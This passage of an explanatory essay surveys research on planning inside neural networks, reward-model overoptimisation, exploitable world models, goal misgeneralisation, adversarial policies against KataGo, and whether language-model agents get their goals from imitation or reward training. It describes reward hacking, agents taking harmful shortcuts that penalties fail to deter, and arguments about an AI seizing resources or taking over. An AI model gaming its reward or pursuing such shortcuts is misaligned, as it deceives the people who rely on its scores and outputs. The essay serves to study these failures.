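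In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Probes given the network's memory did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about its future moves.

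When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when these representations formed.

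A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans represented inside the network. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the network's memory so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength.

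| What the intervention redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random pattern in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These experiments give strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a plan appeared to change for a good reason.

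### Does the network compare its plans?

A network could keep repairing a single plan without comparing it with another. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish a plan (a sequence of future actions) from search, which generates several plans and selects the one with the highest predicted value.

They trained their own DRC network and tested it on hard levels. Their probe predicted box movements with over 90 per cent accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. When they changed the direction the network represented for a box, the agent's action changed to match in 49 per cent of cases on average. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they excluded moves that would obviously get the box stuck and counted a case as a success if the change worked for at least one of the three alternative directions.

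The agent also sometimes walked in circles before making a move it could not undo. Its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these detours than at other times, so the agent seems to have learned to give itself more time to compute. But the researchers found no stored value for each plan, and the benefit of extra time did not depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm would need to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by their definition.

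A year later, a team from the same organisation, FAR.AI, described much of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its plan in groups of activations they call path channels. Each channel has one value per square and stands mainly for movement in one direction. A high value for "right" on a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there. The network builds its plan as follows:

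1. It marks possible first steps next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends these into paths, one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

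In a level with two equally good routes, the network at first represented both, and within two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two competing directions, both routes remained. When they also made the filters that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

This is good evidence that training by reward produced both part of a world model and a way to compare futures. To extend a path, the network has to encode which square each move leads to, and the competition between directions selects one option over another. The network chooses square by square, without scoring each complete plan, which may explain why the earlier probes found no stored values for plans.

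Any planning program consists of simple operations, so describing the mechanism as a set of simple local rules applied many times does not rule out planning. It is less clear how far the finding extends. The network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and its memory has the same layout as the board, which makes this kind of planning easier to learn and to find. Bush and colleagues saw signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

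### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves. It has 109 million parameters and rates above 2,600 on Lichess without any search. If it was trained like AlphaZero's network, it learned more by imitating tree search than directly from reward.

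The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge by rules of thumb. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. Each had a single best line of at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

The researchers then made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that greatly affected the stronger network's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. While the stronger network processed the original position, they replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered position. If this made the right first move less likely, the original activations for that square must have held information that the network needed.

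The square where the player's later move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in a middle layer reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the remaining squares, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, the most important had an average effect of 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

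Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move to that of the first. The network has about 1.5 million numbers of the kind this component uses, and setting just one of the component's numbers to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A separate probe predicted the player's later move with 92 per cent accuracy.

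The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in these puzzles. It may still have learned common combinations as single patterns, so that recognising a sacrifice also activates its representation of the square where checkmate follows. Testing positions that a weaker network gets wrong makes simple patterns a less likely explanation but does not rule out more complex ones. The tests also examined only the best line of play, so they don't show that the network compares it with others.

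In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests and reported that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers several lines of play, which is closer to comparing possible futures. But its look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead failed there or worked normally and was then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. In such cases, the network contains a planning mechanism but acts on something more like habit, so a safety test that found the mechanism would not be enough to predict what the network will do.

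### Planned rhymes

Language models first learn to predict human text, so planning inside them need not come from reward. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

The researchers found activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added activity for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". The model had thus selected a word several steps ahead and chosen the words before it to fit.

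This is planning in the sense of choosing a future action and working towards it. Two candidate words were active at once, but the experiment does not show that the model predicted where each would lead and compared the results. The model may have learned from poems that a line ends with one of a set of rhyming words, and that each rhyme makes certain earlier words more likely. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations from experiments like this one hold only for the prompt studied, while their own analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

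The experiment examined the network's internal activity, not the plans that many newer models write out before they answer. It also gives no reason to think that the model has a goal beyond the poem.

### What the learned planners aim at

The Sokoban networks provide some evidence of a stable goal, which the chess and rhyme experiments did not test for. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing their network towards a poor plan, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. It seems to return to the task of getting boxes onto targets after a disturbance. But the game and its rules stayed the same, so this doesn't show what the network would pursue if its designers no longer wanted boxes on targets. A network can plan competently in new conditions while pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

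The network's plans differ slightly from what the Sokoban reward favours. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so longer routes scored lower. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels do not reflect this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that path connects box and target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser whose learned objective differs harmlessly from the reward.

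This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute over Turner's essay. Branwen predicted that model-free training would lead to agents that plan, and here a descendant of REINFORCE produced one. But the network's plans concern boxes and targets rather than reward, as Turner would expect. Like AlphaZero, the network models only its game, so it could not plan to tamper with its score. The result is therefore little evidence of what a planner that formed inside a more general agent would aim at.

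Planning inside a general agent would also be harder to find. Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance that a Sokoban plan would consist of directions attached to squares, and Jenner and colleagues relied on knowing the best sequence of moves in each chess puzzle. Nobody has a comparable list of the concepts a general agent might use to plan, so failing to find internal planning would be weak evidence that the agent doesn't do it.

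## What each kind of agent does when its objective or model is wrong

An agent can fail because its objective or reward measures the wrong thing, or because its world model predicts the wrong outcome. A trained agent can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward was correct. Researchers have studied these faults in language models, video games and Go, and some experiments test both search and training with the same flaw.

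### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner takes the option with the highest score. If the scores contain errors, the chosen option's score is likely to be too high, so on average the option turns out worse than predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero.

Their simplest example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options with a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With more options, the winner looks better still:

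| Equally good plans | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The overestimate grows roughly with the square root of log n, where n is the number of plans. It is smaller when the plans' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007) still found this pattern after correcting an error in their simulations.

Disappointment is not the same as harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a formula for the case where true values vary too. If values and errors are both normal, independent and zero on average, then

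E[ true value | score ] = score × Var(value) / ( Var(value) + Var(error) )

Suppose the plans' true values and the model's errors in estimating them each have a variance of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans then scores about 4.6 but is really worth about 2.3. The planner gets half of what it expected, but still far more than an average plan would give, and searching more plans would improve the result further.

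Search does harm when the largest errors are much larger than a normal distribution would produce. Turner's argument against searching for the plan an evaluator rates highest relies on such errors, for example a worthless plan that the evaluator scores at 100. Researchers therefore have to measure how a flawed objective's errors are distributed to know whether pursuing it will make things worse or only give disappointing results.

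### Search and training against the same flawed grader

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave search and reinforcement learning the same flawed graders and measured how each performed. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons to serve as the flawed graders.

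A language model then optimised the flawed grade, either through best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-graded of n answers, or through reinforcement learning with the grades as rewards.

The researchers measured how far each method moved the model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here π₀ is the original policy, π is the optimised one, and the average is over answers y that π gives to prompts x. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If π gave each of its answers with twice the original probability, it would be log 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n it follows from n alone:

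KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. The researchers used its square root, d, as their distance, which here is about 1.35. These curves fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β take different values for each method and grader. In both curves, α represents the early benefit of optimising and β represents how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β, and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, best-of-n would give these results:

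| Answers per question (n) | KL | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The first 16 answers bring most of the benefit, and somewhere past 1,000 the search starts to do more harm than good. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it with n up to 60,000, so its fit above 1,000 was a prediction.

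Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and its KL was also higher when its true score began to fall. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods, because a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the grade, which raises KL without adding optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal scores from the flawed grader. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between the flawed and true scores, then reached a higher peak in true score.

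The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that replacing search with training protects an agent from a flawed objective. A larger grader helped because β shrank as the grader grew. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising KL during training, a common safeguard, had the same effect in this set-up as stopping early.

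If the grades had contained only independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would have kept rising, according to the formula above. Gao and colleagues attribute most of its fall to answers unlike any in the grader's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the grader may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They add that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the grader deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

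### How much optimisation the data can support

Designers can collect new human judgements during training and update the grader. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of updating add β d log k to the final score if the coefficients stay the same in each round. Going from one round to two then adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise describes retraining as slowing overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

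Direct alignment methods train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate grader, but they can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for the true quality of the answers. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

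Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move when its designers have only M comparisons. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in true quality among answers, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. When K is small, the gain depends on how far the policy moves. At larger K, the amount of data limits the gain, and moving the policy further only risks overoptimisation. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by about 37 per cent.

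The square root of a logarithm also appears in the optimiser's curse, because both results describe picking the largest of many random quantities. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the predicted relation to M accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best true score, but with the smallest grader a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised calculation of what reinforcement learning would produce, but did not train policies.

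In a 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, an agent that optimises an outcome-based objective over a large enough set of possibilities causes a catastrophe with high probability. Overoptimised answers in laboratory experiments do much less harm, but they show the same change from benefit to harm as optimisation increases.

### Errors that grow along a simulated trajectory

A correct objective is no help if the planner applies it to outcomes that will not happen. World models make small errors at each step, and each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose a model mispredicts a robot's position by e at every step, and the environment multiplies any existing error by L. After h simulated steps, the error is

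e (1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

For an error of 1 centimetre per step, this gives:

| L | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| 1.2 | 26 cm | 11.8 m |

In the pinball example, an imprecise starting position ruins the forecast even if the physics is exactly right. Here the model itself adds a new error at every simulated step. Replanning restarts the simulation from the robot's actual position after each real move, but the robot still chooses each move using the whole simulation, including the errors that build up in it.

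*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) works out how far ahead a planner can trust an imperfect model. It defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The main theorem covers finite environments and any set of policies that includes all small variations on some policy. In such a set, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly, or all the policies have the same value in the model or in the real environment. The proof relies on finding a small change in behaviour that raises the predicted return and lowers the real one. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

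A reversal might involve only a trivial loss, so the paper also derives a safe horizon. Let δ be the largest error in the probability the model gives to any set of next states, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. The model and the real environment cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε in each direction if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

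If ε is 1, the value of one perfect step, this reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with errors of up to 1 per cent is then safe for 11 steps, and one with errors of up to 0.01 per cent is safe for 101. Planning about ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate. These are worst-case guarantees, and a planner may do well over longer horizons in an ordinary environment.

### Plans that work only in the model

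A planner searches for high scores, so it is more likely to encounter the errors in its model that produce them. In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *World Models*) recorded 10,000 runs of random play in a video game where monsters throw fireballs, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained an agent entirely inside the model. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

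In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The researchers then raised a setting called temperature, which made the model's predictions more random, and tested each agent in both the simulation and the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
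|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so training in the two most predictable models was no better than not training. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. It failed because it had nothing to learn from, not because it exploited the model's errors. Higher temperatures gave it fireballs to dodge and made exploits less reliable, but beyond a certain point the model was too random for the agent to learn much.

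This agent acted by following a small trained policy, without planning. The experiment therefore shows that a policy trained in a faulty model keeps the model's errors even when the model is no longer used. A model-free learner in the real environment avoids this because real outcomes correct it, but it needs real trials. If it trains in a simulator instead, it can learn the simulator's errors in the same way.

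*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) provides direct evidence about explicit planners, which improve a plan over several rounds. The researchers carried out the plan from every round instead of only the last. Sometimes an earlier plan solved the problem but the final plan failed, because the search had replaced a working plan with one that the model rated higher. The "adversarial rate" is the share of problems solved in at least one round on which the final plan failed. If a planner solved 40 problems in some round and its final plan failed on 10 of them, the rate would be 25 per cent. By this test, 7 of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner needed repair.

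In earlier experiments with a perfect model, planners mostly failed because they never generated a plan that worked. More search can fix that, but with a faulty model it also gives the planner more chances to replace a good plan with a bad one.

High average accuracy does little to protect an agent from errors in its model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on randomised data, yet none of the gain it predicts for the best-looking action is real. That action lies where data is sparse, so the error there barely affects the average. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 sequence models trained on records of a board game. The models scored between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent on one measure of quality, but against most of them, at least one adversary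 that chose moves to expose errors succeeded almost every time.

### Shorter simulations and cautious planners

The simplest remedy is to simulate fewer steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) starts short simulations from states the agent has actually visited and trains a policy on the results. Simulations of 200 steps were fairly accurate but trained a worse policy than shorter ones, and simulations of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. Single-step simulations were surprisingly hard to beat. In a simulated hopping task, the policy's returns in the model closely matched its real returns, so it had apparently not exploited the model. Murphy describes a later version that sets the length of each simulation based on the model's uncertainty.

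One way to estimate that uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce, so the planner can subtract a penalty based on how much they differ. Suppose three models each predict a return of 8 from one plan, but predict 15, 12 and 0 from another. The second plan has a higher average, 9, but its standard deviation is about 6.5. A penalty of half the standard deviation lowers its score to about 5.8, so the planner chooses the first plan, which still scores 8. The method fails if all the models make the same error, as they may when they learn from the same data.

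Designers can also collect training data from the situations the planner's actions lead to. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) notes that designers usually train models on expert behaviour, but a planner that follows the gradient of its objective can choose actions unlike the expert's. It suggests correcting the trajectories the planner proposes and training the model further on them. On a physical robot, carrying out such a trajectory to see where it really leads may be risky.

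*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) combines a planner with a policy trained to be cautious. The agent follows the plan only if its estimated return is at least as high as the policy's and its estimated safety cost is no higher. The paper reports almost no safety violations in simulated control tasks. However, both return and safety cost are estimated with learned models, so the agent can still follow a bad plan if errors in both estimates favour it.

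### What a model trained on reward leaves out

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model, which learns only to predict rewards, values and moves, evaluates policies poorly when they differ from those that generated its training data. This limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. MuZero's learned move probabilities reduce this problem by steering the search towards actions whose results the model predicts more accurately, so the search works best for actions close to those the policy would have chosen anyway.

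In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can contain enough information for its task but too little for safety. Two situations may promise the same reward but differ in ways that matter for safety. If the courier robot's reward had never depended on children, a model trained to predict that reward might not represent them. If designers later added a guardrail to protect children, the model would then lack the information the guardrail needed. The advantage LeCun describes, changing an objective without retraining, therefore depends on the model having kept information that its original objective did not require.

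Wang and colleagues also argue that researchers cannot judge safety from predictive accuracy alone, because harm depends on what happens between a prediction and an action. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. Its model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves the robot too little time to stop.

### A right reward and a wrong lesson

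A trained policy can fail even when its reward was always correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns its reward by touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they usually ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way.

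This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agents kept their skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. The reward function contained no error that a designer could have found. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour reaching the coin. Moving the coin in a small percentage of training levels made the failure much less common.

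In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was worthwhile. When keys were plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. They had apparently come to value a means to the reward for its own sake, much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect more capable systems to do.

An explicit planner with the intended objective would have avoided the CoinRun failure if its world model was accurate and its horizon was long enough. It would simulate a path to the coin and a path to the end of the level, and score each by whether it touched the coin, regardless of where the coin usually was. It would then take the path to the coin.

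This works because the game's program already contains an object called a coin, which designers can name in the objective. If they had to train the objective on examples from the same levels, it could instead learn to reward reaching the end, and the planner would then run past the coin as competently as the policy did. MuZero can make this error because it learns to predict reward from experience. A learned value function can also cause it. Suppose the planner looks five steps ahead and the coin is eight steps away, off the usual route. No simulation reaches the coin, so the planner relies on the value function. In training, the highest values lay towards the right, so the planner may go that way and miss the coin.

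Planning therefore prevents goal misgeneralisation only if designers can specify the goal in a way that still identifies it correctly in new situations. Byrnes argues against LeCun that nobody knows how to do this for a general assistant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests that goal misgeneralisation is related to model exploitation, since a misgeneralising agent can be seen as exploiting a world model in which the training conditions always hold.

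### Whether more search repairs a flawed policy

Go is a cleaner test of which errors search can correct, because the program's world model is the exact rules and its objective, winning, is the intended one. Only its learned move probabilities and position values can be wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, which combines a trained network with tree search much as AlphaZero does.

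The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at search settings that make KataGo superhuman, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary. It leads KataGo to build a group of stones in a large ring, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the group as safe until the group can no longer be saved. Strong human players have learned to use the same method.

Extra search made KataGo lose less often, but the adversary still won most games when KataGo ran ten million rounds of search per move. The network's blind spot affects the search in two ways. The network gives the saving moves a low probability, so the search rarely tries them. When the search does explore a line that loses the group, it usually stops before the capture and uses the same network to evaluate the position.

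Further training did not fully fix the weakness either. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, including training on the known attack and using a different kind of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

Branwen's point that search converges on the true outcome of the game holds with unlimited search, but these results show that a learned error can persist through far more search than the program needs to beat every human in normal play. Because an opponent had to look for the error, the results are weak evidence of how often such a program fails by accident.

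The table sets out how each fault affects the two kinds of agent.

| Fault | Effect on explicit planners | Effect on trained policies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective or reward | More search finds more options that the objective overrates. A corrected objective takes effect at the next decision. | Training strengthens overrated behaviour that the agent has tried. A correction requires more training. | Gao and colleagues found that true scores rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but best-of-n has no world model. |
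| Wrong world model | The planner favours plans that succeed only in simulation, and errors grow with the horizon. | A policy trained in the model keeps its errors. One trained in the real environment avoids them but needs real trials. | *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* tested planners. Ha and Schmidhuber tested a policy trained in a model. |
| Right reward, wrong lesson | The planner avoids the fault if its objective still identifies the goal in new situations. A learned objective or value function can bring it back. | The policy competently pursues something that went along with reward in training. | Langosco and colleagues tested trained policies. The effect on planners is an inference. |
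| Flawed learned guidance, with correct rules and objective | Search repairs the flaw only where it reaches the real consequences. | The policy acts on the flaw directly. | Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo against an adversary trained to beat it. |

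## Where language-model agents stand and what they pursue

The most capable agents today are language models that use tools to run programs, browse the web and edit files. They are trained policies by design, but they also write out reasoning before they act, and some of it looks like planning. How closely they resemble explicit planners depends on what each stage of training contributes and on how the written reasoning affects their actions.

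### How developers build a language-model agent

Developers combine several methods, roughly in this order:

1. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, most of it written by people. This is imitation learning.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the network imitates a smaller set of chosen examples, such as experts' worked solutions.
3. In reward training, it produces its own answers, and rewards from human ratings or automatic checks adjust its weights.
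4. In use, it writes reasoning before it acts, then receives the result of the action as further text.
5. Sometimes a program has it generate several answers or actions and picks one of them.

The first three stages are amortised optimisation, and the fifth is direct optimisation over a few candidates. Written reasoning falls somewhere between the two because the network does extra computation for each case, as in direct optimisation, but a trained policy chooses every word, as in amortised optimisation.

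### Whether imitation or reward supplies the ability

Steven Byrnes warns about ruthless AI agents but largely exempts language models. In 2026 he argued that their ability still comes mostly from imitation. He accepts that reward training makes them much more useful, but he sees it as a small change to what they have already learned by imitation.

One of his reasons is that training by reward provides much less information than training by imitation. Suppose a model writes an answer 10,000 tokens long and a checker marks it right or wrong. The mark provides at most one bit of information. If the model instead learns to imitate a human text of the same length, and each token provides one bit that the model could not have predicted, it receives 10,000 bits. If developers split their computation equally between the two methods, reward would supply about 0.01 per cent of the information, the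 figure Byrnes suggests.

A commenter replied that the effect on the network may be larger, because the update for a rewarded answer reinforces every part of the answer, much as if the model were imitating it.

Byrnes also cites models' written reasoning, which has become odd in places but still reads mostly like human text. Heavy reward training that checks only the final answer should let the reasoning drift away from ordinary language, because nothing rewards keeping it readable. The readable text is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could compute in new ways internally and still record the results in familiar words, as mathematicians do with their insights.

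Yue and colleagues supplied more direct evidence in 2025 by comparing models before and after reward training. If the trained model could solve a problem, the earlier version could generally solve it too, given something like 1,000 attempts. Byrnes measures such gains in bits of selection:

bits = log₂ (probability of success after / probability of success before)

In his made-up example, imitation raises a model's chance of completing a task from almost nothing to 0.1 per cent, and reward training then raises it to 90 per cent. If "almost nothing" means one in 10¹⁰⁰, imitation contributes 322 bits and reward training about 10, though those 10 bits turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

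ProRL, a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues, is the main evidence on the other side. After unusually long reward training, their model succeeded every time on some tasks that the original model had never solved, however many answers the researchers sampled. They concluded that reward training can discover new solutions.

Byrnes doubts this. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the original model has a 10 per cent chance of getting each one right. It completes the task once in 10²⁰ attempts on average, so nobody could run enough attempts to expect a success. If reward training raises the chance to 95 per cent per step, the model completes the task 36 per cent of the time, although it could already do every step. Greater reliability on steps the model could already do may therefore explain the ProRL result, though the calculation doesn't prove that it does. Testing the original model on each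 step separately would help settle the question.

In principle, reward can teach an agent far more than this, since AlphaZero learned chess and Go without any human games. Byrnes thinks reward training teaches language models nothing on that scale today. He also warns that the experiments he cites used older, openly available models, so their results may understate the effects of current training.

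Developers' spending suggests that reward training has a substantial effect. Outsiders guess that it uses from 20 per cent to more than half of the computation spent on training a model, though none of these guesses is reliable. Companies would be unlikely to pay for so much of it if more pretraining helped them as much. One commenter estimated that ten times as much pretraining removes only about 11 per cent of the remaining avoidable prediction error. Much of what a model learns from text is also irrelevant to its users, whereas reward training trains it directly on tasks they care about.

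*RL in Name Only?* argues that, under the usual assumptions, reward training amounts to supervised learning on the model's own answers, guided by their results. Those assumptions are that the state is just the text so far and that every piece of an answer gets an equal share of the final reward. In tests on school mathematics and number puzzles, repeated fine-tuning on right and wrong answers worked about as well as GRPO. If this holds more widely, pretraining and reward training differ mainly in whose text the model learns from.

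### Where the goals come from

Counting bits is a poor guide to what a model will pursue, because most of the information in a language model concerns facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery sells, while goals and methods of reasoning may need very little. The courier robot's street map contains far more information than its destination address, but changing the address is enough to send it somewhere else. A commenter made this objection to Byrnes, who largely agreed.

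Byrnes added that imitation can also supply goals. A model that has only imitated people may continue the words "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. Once the model has tools, a continuation like that can become an action.

If all of a model's goals came from imitating people, there would be an argument that it is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction, although they see advanced reward-seeking agents as a grave threat. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that gained such control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person, and its training discourages poor imitation.

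One of the six objections they answer is that the imitator might contain a planner. According to this objection, the network may need a component that decides what to pay attention to in order to predict people well. That component's goal would be accurate prediction, and it might try to take over the world's resources to achieve it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and that the component would have no reason to think its choices affect the outside world. Until the network finishes a prediction, the component's choices have visible effects only inside the computation. A simple model limited to the computation therefore explains everything the component has experienced. A model in which its choices also change events on Earth is more complex, and no evidence supports it.

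Reward training weakens this argument in two ways. First, it favours whatever earns reward, whether or not a person would do it. Second, an agent with tools can observe its actions changing files and websites, and its reward may depend on those changes, so its experience supports the larger model. Imitation training can have the same problem, because one company can train a model to imitate reasoning written by another company's reward-trained model, and the copy may acquire habits that don't come from human text.

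The usual penalty on KL divergence from the starting model may not prevent this drift. Suppose the starting model takes a harmful shortcut in one answer in a million, and the shortcut earns one point more than honest work. A policy that always takes the shortcut has a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.14 points, so the shortcut still scores higher than honest work.

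Byrnes expects that more reward training will dilute the decency that models pick up from human text, but nobody knows how quickly. He contrasts the ruthless goal-seeking of some recent models with the bad but recognisably human behaviour of Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he believes was trained without reinforcement learning.

### Whether written reasoning is planning

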